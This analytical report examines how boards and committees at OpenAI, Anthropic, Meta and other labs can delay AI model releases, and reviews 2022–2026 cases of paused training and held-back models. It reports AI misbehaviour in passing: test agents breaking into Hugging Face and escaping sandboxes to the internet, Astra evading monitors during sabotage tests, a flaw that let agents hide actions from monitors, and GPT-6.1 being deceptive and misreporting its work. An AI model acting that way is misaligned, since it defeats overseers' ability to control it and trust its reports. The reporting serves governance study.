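OpenAI has described the powers of its directors in several ways since 2024, and the differences matter for who can delay a model.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) began in May 2024 with chief executive Sam Altman as a member, so he was helping to oversee his own release decisions. It spent 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety processes and recommended independent oversight. That September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the SSC would become an independent committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Quora's chief executive Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel. Altman was no longer a member. Company leaders would brief the committee on major releases,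 and the committee, along with the full board, could delay a launch.

In the same announcement, OpenAI promised to write a single framework with clear success criteria for launches, which the SSC would approve. By approving the criteria, directors help set the release standard for every later model, which could affect launch dates more than reading one safety report at the end. For o1, the committee reviewed both the criteria and the test results.

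In February 2025 OpenAI still said the committee itself could delay releases. Two months later, the Preparedness Framework let the committee see how the process works, review decisions and demand reports, but gave the board the power to reverse a decision or order a different course. That could be just a drafting choice, but if the committee has to persuade the full board, it needs the agreement of a body that includes Altman.

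In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware largely settled who can halt an OpenAI release. OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Both officials supervise charities in their states and could have challenged the change in court, but they agreed not to object in return for certain conditions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) remains a committee of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The SSC can order safety measures, including halting a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds. Its chair may attend the commercial company's board meetings but may not be a member of that board.

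The committee can stop a model that has passed every written test, but a release doesn't require its approval. On paper, OpenAI's directors therefore add no sign-off wait in the ordinary case. If they object, they can add a good deal of testing and rework, and the rules set no limit on how long that could take.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The framework adds a role for the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which supplies the company's models in the EU and oversees their risks for the purposes of EU law. The document creates no new vote on releases and refers to the Preparedness Framework for who approves a deployment.

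The newer document widens the risks that managers have to weigh. The Preparedness Framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, while the newer document includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs more than $1 billion. Staff must present important changes to the SSC and the Irish board "for oversight". That is weaker than the approval OpenAI promised the SSC in 2024, although the two promises may concern different documents.

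California's law also lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework. For a company of OpenAI's size the fine is small, and the publicity would probably hurt more.

### OpenAI since the summer of 2026

The people who prepare the case for a release have changed. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a Turkish newspaper report from July 2026, says that Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety, has left. Saachi Jain replaced him, at first temporarily, and the safety department now answers to Amelia Glaese, the vice-president for research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that merging research and safety would give safety engineers a say in design and launch decisions much earlier. That is a good reason if early involvement prevents late surprises, but Glaese is also responsible for the research that the safety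 department's findings might hold up.

In August, the Financial Times and OpenAI disagreed about whether OpenAI still had a Preparedness team. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relays the newspaper's report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff by subject. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and that the leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks all report to Jain. In both accounts, separate people are responsible for separate risks.

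This matters to directors because SSC members have to rely on whoever combines the separate findings. In the first version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gave the Preparedness team the technical work and had it write regular reports for the Safety Advisory Group. If nobody below Jain combines the findings, the directors may get several specialist reports and have to form the overall judgement themselves, which could take them longer or lead them to defer to management.

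OpenAI has also added gates lower in the organization. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring that pages the safety, security and research teams when a model in training or testing appears to have crossed a critical security boundary. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, whereas a release goes ahead if the SSC is in doubt.

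By September staff also had to complete a "blocking" alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended, before colleagues could use the model. In November OpenAI said that the determinations in its stage-by-stage reviews "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the SSC. In 2025 the group was to review the reports for every covered deployment. The word "may" could mean that OpenAI has loosened that duty, or only that the newer text covers many small training decisions that it doesn't want to send to a senior group.

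The first serious test of these rules was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI judged to have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability. At that level, the Preparedness Framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August, eleven days after deciding that Astra might be Critical, it still described the update as future work. By then it had paused some training and continued other work under stricter controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that the model was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

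A strict reader could argue that the halt should have covered all Astra development from early August. OpenAI could answer that the rule applies once it has designated a model Critical, and that it had set the standard by then. The order of events still shows a weakness in the gate. The same managers decide when a model has crossed the threshold and whether it may be released, so they can announce both decisions on the same day.

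OpenAI released Astra two days later, along with its *Safety overview* (2026). In the overview, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to sabotage a task. The other results were mostly improvements, including fewer attempts to get around security restrictions. Under the framework, Altman or his delegate had to decide whether this balance was acceptable.

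OpenAI's posts of 18 August, 1 September and 3 September do not mention the SSC or the board. The committee may well have reviewed Astra in private, but outsiders have no dates to show whether a review took an hour or a week.

The committee's new member, Paul Christiano, also attends the commercial company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. Christiano does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He says he is neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's practices in particular by joining.

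His arrival may change how often the committee uses its formal rules, though not the rules themselves. A technically expert director who thinks the industry's risk is too high would presumably ask for more tests, which would lengthen the work rather than the wait for approval. As an observer, he may also learn of release plans earlier, which would let him raise objections while there is still time to address them.

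Directors may soon have better information as well. Under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models. If their findings reach the SSC, its members will rely less on management's report and may catch mistakes that managers missed.

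### Anthropic's policy and its trust

Much like OpenAI's framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. Under the May 2025 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, decided whether to go ahead with a model. They had to share the decision and the underlying reports with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before moving forward. Directors therefore had notice and perhaps a day or two to object, but the executives did not have to wait for a response.

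The board had firmer power over the policy itself, since changes needed its approval after consultation with the trust. Directors could therefore help set the standard for releases without voting on any particular model.

The trust is a group of people with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic gave it a special class of shares for electing directors, and the portion of board seats it could fill grew in stages to a majority. The trustees influence releases indirectly. They choose directors, the directors can dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive decides about models. This might make an executive more careful before a launch, because nobody wants to explain a disaster to directors chosen by the trust. But the process is slow, so the trustees could do little to stop a release that executives had already scheduled for the following week.

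The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, even if no one objected to continuing. The February 2026 rewrite dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Supporters of requiring a pause only when a lab has a lead can argue that a lab that stops alone loses influence to less careful rivals without making anyone safer. But leads in this industry are usually short, so such a pause may seldom happen. The condition also returns the decision to executives, who have to judge how far ahead their lab is.

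OpenAI has a similar exception with tighter conditions. It may relax its own requirements if a rival releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

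Google DeepMind's framework is closer to a true gate. Once a model reaches a critical capability level, the company may make it generally available only after an internal governance body has judged its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, written by staff, that the model's risks are acceptable. But the governance body is part of management, and the framework gives Alphabet's directors no stated role in a release.

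### Founder control in votes and offices

At Meta, Zuckerberg is both chairman and chief executive, and he held about 61% of the votes in 2025. He does not own anything like 61% of the company. Most of his shares carry ten votes each, while the shares that the public buys carry one. If a founder owned every ten-vote share and those made up 13.5% of all shares, his portion of the votes would be

$$\frac{10 \times 0.135}{10 \times 0.135 + 1 \times 0.865} \approx 61\%$$

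Zuckerberg has enough votes to elect every director, so Meta's new safety review depends on people he can replace. Independent directors could still refuse to approve criteria they found too weak, and their resignation would be embarrassing. Finding replacements would delay a determined founder, but the review couldn't stop him for long.

Elon Musk's position at xAI is even stronger. SpaceX, where he is chief executive and controls most of the votes, bought the lab in February 2026. xAI's August 2025 framework assigns staff to particular risks but gives the directors no role in releases. It also gives safety managers no way to prevail in a disagreement with Musk about a launch.

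Anthropic's founders will also hold a slim majority of votes on general matters after the company's listing. But the trust can appoint most of the directors, so the founders cannot use their votes to replace a board that opposes them. When comparing labs, it is more useful to look at who can remove the directors than at how many votes the founder has.

### How researchers scored the rules

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, December 2025) graded the published frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria fall into four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, which covers who is responsible for decisions and who checks them.

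Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that followed the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%, so the low scores weren't just due to some companies lagging behind others.

Rules for stopping were among the weakest points. Almost none of the companies specified capability thresholds at which they would pause development, and almost none quantified the risk they would tolerate. Without either, the decision to proceed depends on the judgement of whoever must approve it. OpenAI's rule to halt development at the Critical level still left room for argument, because in 2025 the company had not yet written the standard that would end the halt.

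The scores measure only written frameworks, so a lab with a vague one might still have careful managers, and a lab with a high score might ignore its own rules. The study does not directly address release speed, but its results suggest that few labs had an approval gate firm enough for anyone to measure its effect.

### Approvals that came late or not at all

The best-documented cases come from OpenAI, partly because its board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and the people involved have been arguing about it since.

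Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman, said on *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. Altman has said he disagrees with her recollection of events. Bret Taylor, who became chairman after the dismissal, replied that an outside law firm's review had found that the board did not dismiss Altman over concerns about product safety or the pace of development. His reply does not contradict her account of the launch. OpenAI also had some reason to think the launch was minor, since it presented ChatGPT as a research preview and customers could already use similar models. Several executives sat on the board at the time, so Toner's complaint is in effect that the outside directors did not know.

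OpenAI broke no approval rule by launching ChatGPT, because its board had no approval gate. The Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI ran with Microsoft did have one, but Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times in June 2024 that it did not stop Microsoft from testing an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without approval. His source was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. It later confirmed that they had, and said that the joint board had not reviewed them beforehand but approved them afterwards.

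Keach Hagey (2025) gave more detail in a Wall Street Journal excerpt from her book *The Optimist*. She reported that in the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint body had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the body had approved only one. Later, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need the joint body's review. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who denied saying this.

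These accounts come from people who were in conflict with Altman or from reporters who spoke to them, and each incident might have an innocent explanation, such as a misunderstanding about what the rules covered. Together, the incidents suggest that the joint body depended on executives to bring cases to it. Directors who wanted to know whether the approval gate had worked had to ask for documents themselves.

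By 2024 OpenAI had its own staff process for releases, and the pressure was now to test quickly. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressured to finish testing GPT-4o in a single week so that the company could launch it in May. According to the newspaper, OpenAI had sent invitations to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. A spokeswoman said that the company "didn't cut corners" on safety but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

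OpenAI has given a more reassuring account of the same launch. It reported in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a scheme in which AI firms describe their safety practices, that more than 100 outside testers, speaking 45 languages between them, tried out versions of GPT-4o over several months. Both accounts can be true. Outsiders may have spent months attacking early versions while staff had a week for the formal danger tests on a version close to the final one. If so, the early work would have found many problems, but there would have been almost no time to act on a bad result from the final check, on which the approvers relied.

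The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had only days for some newer models, compared with several months before. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Heidecke, who then led safety at OpenAI, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness, and cited automated tests as a reason for the shorter times. The updated Preparedness Framework, published the same week, made automated tests the standard first step.

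Automation can legitimately shorten testing, because a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. It is less useful for finding dangers that nobody has thought to test for, as in the GPT-4 tester's story. Shorter testing could therefore mean a more efficient process or a lower standard, and its length alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Reports published after the launch

Late safety reports are a weaker sign of trouble, because a lab can finish its tests on time and be slow to write them up. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short first model card about three weeks later. Google said that the early release was experimental and that it had tested the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August. Critics at rival labs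 accused xAI of ignoring normal practice, and Dan Hendrycks, an xAI safety adviser, denied that the company had skipped dangerous-capability tests.

OpenAI's explanation depends on which models a lab's own rules cover. If only "frontier" models need a full report, managers can avoid some of the work by classifying a model as less than frontier. OpenAI may have classified GPT-4.1 honestly, since the company already had stronger models.

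A missing model card matters more to a board than to the staff who ran the tests, because directors need a written account to review. If the card isn't finished by launch day, directors have either read a draft or relied on a conversation.

### Why a gate that yields shows no delay

Suppose that one release in four raises a safety concern that would take 20 days to fix. Let $c$ be the share of releases with such a concern, $d$ the days needed to fix it, and $h$ the chance that the approvers insist on the repair when managers press them to launch. The average delay per release is then

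$$D = c \times h \times d$$

Approvers cause an average delay of 5 days if they always insist, 1 day if they insist one time in five, and zero if they always give way. A lab whose models never raised a concern would also have no delay, so its launch dates would look the same as those of a lab whose approvers always give way, even though the second lab releases flawed models a quarter of the time.

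Shortened testing also hides the effect. If a lab's rules call for 30 days of tests but its managers have set a launch date 7 days away, the testers may finish in 7 days, so that the approvers sign on time and the product launches on schedule. Someone comparing this lab with one that has no approval rule would find no difference and might conclude that approval causes no delay. But the comparison would only measure the effect of 7 days of testing, not the 30 days the rules require.

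The Bing test in India is the extreme case because the joint body approved it after it had begun, making the wait for sign-off negative. A log that recorded only whether the body had approved each deployment would have shown this one as compliant.

To distinguish a quick approval process from a weak one, an outsider would need to know when the approvers first saw the evidence, whether the launch date was already public by then, and how often they had sent a model back. OpenAI's public account of Astra includes none of this information for the SSC.

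The skipped approvals may count slightly in favour of the sign-off view. People rarely skip a step they expect to be quick, so the executives who bypassed the joint body may have expected it to delay them. They may also have forgotten about it or believed that it didn't apply.

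## Releases and training runs that were held back, and who held them

Approvers who always end up approving don't change launch dates, so the most useful cases are those in which somebody held a model back. Most of the well-documented cases date from the second half of 2026. That July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. In the following months, both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own work to improve security.

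The table lists the main known cases. The time lost on a release is the gap between its planned and actual dates, but labs seldom publish a planned date. The last column shows whether anyone has publicly described a board of directors ordering, extending or approving the delay.

| What the lab held back | When | Time lost | Who decided | What the time went on | Board action described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
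| First version of Claude (Anthropic) | Summer 2022 to March 2023 | Over 6 months, with no planned date | Chief executive | Safety tests | None |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022 to March 2023 | 7 months from training to release, with no planned date | OpenAI | Testing, safety training, product work | None, but a joint body with Microsoft reviewed it |
| Claude Opus 3.5 (Anthropic) | Due in 2024 | Never released | Unknown | Unknown | None |
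| Open-weight model (OpenAI) | July to August 2025 | About 3 weeks | Chief executive announced it | Extra safety tests | None |
| Training of models meant for release (OpenAI) | Summer 2026 | 2 weeks | Nobody named | Securing research systems | None |
| Largest planned training run (OpenAI) | Until 28 August 2026 | At least 10 days | Nobody named | Smaller test runs, new safeguards | None |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 7 August to 3 September 2026 | Part of 27 days, perhaps more | Nobody named | Safeguards and security | None |
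| Higher-risk training environments (Anthropic) | August 2026 | Several weeks | Nobody named | Alignment and security | None |
| A Muse model (Meta) | By September 2026 | Unknown | Zuckerberg defended it | Safety and security concerns | None |
| Training of the most capable models (OpenAI) | 20 September to 1 October 2026 | 11 days | Nobody named | Finding and fixing security flaws | None |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Due in October 2026 | Cancelled | Nobody named | Work moved to later models | None |
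| Pretraining of the next model (Anthropic) | November 2026 to January 2027 | At least 6 weeks | Chief executive announced it | Security and alignment | None |

Boards may have stayed out of these decisions or taken part in private. A private role is more plausible in some cases than in others.

### Early cases

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, its staff and outside experts tested the model, trained it to refuse harmful requests and prepared it for use in products. OpenAI later wrote that GPT-4 was the first model to go before the Deployment Safety Board it ran with Microsoft. The company did not say how long the review took or whether testing continued during it. It had not announced a launch date either, so outsiders can't tell how much of the seven months was delay rather than ordinary work on a new kind of product.

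Time magazine reported in 2024 that Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022, and that chief executive Dario Amodei held it back for more safety tests, partly because he worried about starting an AI race. The race began anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In this account, Amodei delayed the release by several months without a board asking him to.

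OpenAI's open-weight model, which anyone would be able to download, is the only release in the table with both a planned date and an actual one. In July 2025, according to Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ*, Altman postponed it a second time, indefinitely, for more safety checks, saying the company could not take the model back once it was out. The launch had been due the following week, and OpenAI released the model on 5 August, about three weeks late. Before the release, staff tried to make the model as dangerous as they could by retraining it, and the Safety Advisory Group, which answers to management, reviewed the results.

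Even in this case, safety work may not have taken the whole three weeks. Rambler also reports that Aidan Clark, an OpenAI vice-president, called the model phenomenal but said the team needed more time to perfect it.

### GPT-6 Astra, from finding to release

OpenAI began to slow its research before it had found anything alarming in Astra. Right after the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped all frontier model runs on research computers that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way of running code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time to decide which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, including some of Astra's training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, telling a security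 conference in early August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra. Staff had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests over the previous few days (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI also said it was pausing any Astra work that fell short of its stricter security rules and testing its safeguards more heavily. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay the release.

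Less than a day passed between the conclusion and the public announcement of a pause. If directors took part in the decision to pause, they did so overnight or had followed the tests as the results came in. They had more time to influence later decisions, since OpenAI took nearly four weeks to release the model.

By 18 August a significant number of Astra jobs had yet to be moved to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, so the research that might justify a release could continue while other work was on hold. The company acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research".

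OpenAI's largest planned training run was also still on hold, and the company restarted it on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI said the run was one of several intended for future versions of Astra. The hold could not have delayed GPT-6 Astra, which the company released within a week of the restart. The delay affects whichever later model depends on the run, and OpenAI has not said which one that is.

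When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, it cited two results to support its judgement that the safeguards were good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests that use tricks to get around a model's rules, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff also took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in and added bait: security systems that a model might attack instead of doing its task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went for the bait in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

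Those results don't measure what the August delay achieved. OpenAI traces part of Astra's better behaviour to pretraining, which came long before August, so Astra might have done nearly as well a month earlier. The delay had clearer benefits elsewhere, especially isolated research systems and monitoring that can stop a model mid-task.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical. At the time of the announcement, on 7 August, Astra was still "upcoming" and had no public launch date, so part of the 27 days was probably ordinary preparation. But the earlier two-week pause covered some of Astra's training and could have added to the delay.

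OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing that its safeguards were sufficient, and it was still running a new round of attacks on those safeguards when it made the announcement. Any earlier approval overlapped with unfinished testing and engineering, which would have delayed the launch anyway. Going by the public dates, a finished model could have waited at most two days for approval.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

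OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 for use in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, the company confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not release the model.

*OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Journal report that the model was more deceptive in testing than the previous version and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* includes a fuller explanation from Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems. The model fell short on staying within what users had authorised and on telling them what work it had done, but it improved on "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. Reducing laziness conflicts with keeping the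 model within its authorisation, since a model that pushes past every obstacle is more likely to push past one that someone put there on purpose.

The reason was a failed test, so this is a case of rework. Beaumont reports that OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns. Jain publicly explained the decision, but none of these reports identifies who made it. Under the company's rules, the decision was up to the chief executive or a delegate.

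The length of the delay cannot be stated, because OpenAI does not plan to repair GPT-6.1 and release it under that name. It will use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, according to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. Most of the pretraining work is therefore kept, and the delay lasts from the planned October date until a successor passes the tests. Customers may barely notice a gap. OpenAI had introduced two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before, and a spokesperson promised more soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

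Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but thinks no private company should make it. A company earns more by having the best model on the market, some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic, and competitors might not be as careful. He calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", meaning that no government took part. His argument applies to a company's directors as well as its managers, because both answer to the same business.

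The case shows that managers can hold back their own flagship model, even at an embarrassing moment, which is evidence against the view that only outside directors do so. Outside pressure may have had the same effect as board oversight, since OpenAI had been under scrutiny since July and AI executives were due to meet Donald Trump the next day. Managers might also have expected the directors to object and acted first.

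### What the Safety and Security Committee did

No public account of either Astra model describes the SSC approving, delaying or refusing anything. Neither the news reports on GPT-6.1 nor OpenAI's posts about GPT-6 Astra mention the committee.

The strongest claim about the committee's role comes from Сизов (2026), *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian news article that relays TechCrunch's reporting. It reports that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models such as Astra. This goes further than the company's rules, which let the committee halt a release but don't require its consent. The article doesn't say that the committee has used this power. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, had not commented publicly on the summer's security incidents, and OpenAI did not answer when TechCrunch asked what he thought of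 the company's approach to safety after them.

A year earlier, in an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter declined to say whether his four-person panel had ever used its authority to halt a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee may therefore have delayed a model without anyone outside knowing.

Reports attribute OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 to test results, and the model's failures were serious enough that managers would not have needed a new director to point them out. Paul Christiano announced his arrival on the committee on 9 September, six days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and 19 days before it dropped GPT-6.1. He wrote that he hoped to provide expertise "in a critical moment", but the dates are the only evidence that his arrival influenced the decision.

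The committee may have read the reports on GPT-6 Astra and agreed with the managers, which would have caused little or no delay. Or it may have insisted on some of the work done in August, in which case OpenAI's posts omit an important part of the story. Nobody has offered evidence for the second possibility.

### Pauses in training

OpenAI paused training again on 20 September 2026, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Beaumont reported that the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI gave no date for resuming and did not say who had to be confident.

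OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of the research systems. They escaped from their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet by using previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. Engineers then patched the software and tightened the network restrictions.

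Eleven days seems short for finding and repairing that many faults, so little of that time was probably spent waiting for a decision. It is less clear whether the repairs were complete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety groups, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. A director asked to approve the restart would also have needed the repairs verified to make a sound decision.

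OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September, during a week when it had stopped training its most capable models. A model that is nearly ready can still launch while training is stopped, so a pause affects releases months later, if at all.

Anthropic also paused its own higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks in August 2026, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next frontier model in January instead of November, a longer delay of at least six weeks. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WSOC-TV.

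Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision. OpenAI's pauses followed break-ins or a worrying test result, whereas Anthropic raised its standard in advance. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had moved dozens of technical employees to safety work, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders.

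The staff transfers make the effect on the release date hard to predict. Pretraining comes early in development, so a six-week delay there will usually delay every later step by the same amount. Anthropic might recover some of that time by using the delay to improve the training data or the method. It might also lose more than six weeks, because the people who moved to safety work are not preparing the next model, and their old teams will still be without them after January.

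Neither report mentions Anthropic's board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The directors presumably knew about the delay, since the company had listed on the stock market eleven days earlier and a delay to its next flagship matters to shareholders. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed. But the directors' knowing about the delay doesn't mean their approval was required, and both reports describe it as the company's choice, announced by its chief executive.

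Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its formal pledge to pause, arguing in remarks quoted by Axios that pausing alone could leave the world less safe. It then delayed its own model without waiting for other labs. This counts against the idea that labs slow down only when a written rule or an independent body forces them to. It is weaker evidence about future releases, because chief executives can cancel the delays they order.

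### Whether a founder also waits

Meta's board can't hold up a release for long against Zuckerberg's wishes. In August 2026, PYMNTS portrayed Meta as moving faster than OpenAI in the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. A month later, ETV Bharat reported Zuckerberg as saying that Meta had delayed the launch of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

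Zuckerberg had an interest in telling this story because it supports his view that companies can handle safety individually. But if the delay happened as he described it, founder control didn't prevent it. In that case, $B_m$ and $R_m$ in the earlier formula, the time a lab without a board gate spends on its release bar and on rework, are above zero at Meta as well.

Meta and other founder-controlled labs have also missed dates for reasons unrelated to safety. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had put off Behemoth, the largest model in its Llama 4 family, from April to June and then to the autumn or later, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Elon Musk had said that xAI would release Grok 3 by the end of 2024, and it came out in February 2025. Mark Zuckerberg and Musk could each have ordered a launch on the original date, but the model would have been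 poor or unfinished.

These cases cannot show how much longer the same labs would have taken with a board approval gate. That would require knowing whether independent directors would have set a higher standard for Muse than Zuckerberg did, and Meta has not published the standard he used.

### OpenAI's explanation for its slower pace

In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". It cited pauses in internal training and the decision on GPT-6.1 as examples of taking more time to meet its safety standards. The requirements include safety cases and stronger evidence, throughout training, that a model behaves as intended. The company also decided to train frontier models without live internet access.

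In this statement about its release bar and rework, the company attributes the slower pace to its standards and does not mention waiting for approval.

OpenAI's safety reviews before internal use and before public release resemble a sign-off, but management, not the board, controls them. OpenAI hasn't published how long they take. If each held up a model for three days, and no other work filled the time, the two would add six days.

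OpenAI also did not compare its pace with what it would have been under the old rules, so readers can't tell whether the requirements delay releases by days or months. According to the Greek technology site Infocom, OpenAI argues for shared safety standards across the industry and says it had to decide on its own pause without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards. The company therefore has a reason to stress the burden, since it wants its rivals to accept the same rules. Still, the details it gave elsewhere, such as the failed tests on GPT-6.1 and the flaws found in September, make its claim that the requirements slow releases believable.

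### Delays that leave no record

The public record includes only the delays that somebody announced or a reporter discovered. The delay of Claude Opus 3.5 is known because Anthropic had said the model would come out in 2024. By November, Amodei would say only that it would arrive "at some point", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. The next Opus model was Opus 4, released in May 2025. Amodei gave no reason for the delay. Safety tests may have held Opus 3.5 back, or it may have been too expensive to run, or disappointing, as new models at OpenAI and Google reportedly were at the time.

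Labs also have more reason to announce some delays than others. A safety pause after a break-in reassures customers and governments, but a delay because directors couldn't find a date to meet does not. A lab that has not announced a launch date can also absorb a week's wait without telling anyone. The public record therefore captures long stretches of rework well but is very poor evidence of short waits for a signature, which are what the sign-off view predicts. People can lose track of even a publicised pause. OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that training had resumed on the 1st, but Infocom relays that TechCrunch, for its report on OpenAI's proposals at the end of November, asked the company whether the pause was still going on.

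A little arithmetic shows how much the silence about boards is worth. Let $q$ be the share of delays in which a board played a part, and $m$ the chance that outsiders would hear of it when one did. If the cases are independent, the chance of hearing about no board in $n$ delays is

$$P = (1 - qm)^n$$

OpenAI and Anthropic account for eight of the delays since 2025: the open-weight model, the two holds on training in the summer of 2026, both Astra models, the September pause and Anthropic's two. Suppose boards had a part in half of all delays. If outsiders always heard about a board's part, the chance that they would hear of none in these eight cases would be 0.4%. If they heard about it one time in five, the chance would be 43%, and the lack of reports would be almost no evidence that boards were not involved.

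The right value of $m$ probably depends on how much the directors and managers disagreed. A fight over a release would probably leak. The fight over Altman's dismissal in 2023 did, and the Wall Street Journal learned about GPT-6.1 before OpenAI announced anything. If a director asked for one more test and managers agreed the same afternoon, that would probably stay private. The record is therefore decent evidence that no board has recently forced a delay on unwilling managers at these two labs, but poor evidence about quieter influence. The eight cases are also less independent than the formula assumes, because five come from one company within about three months.

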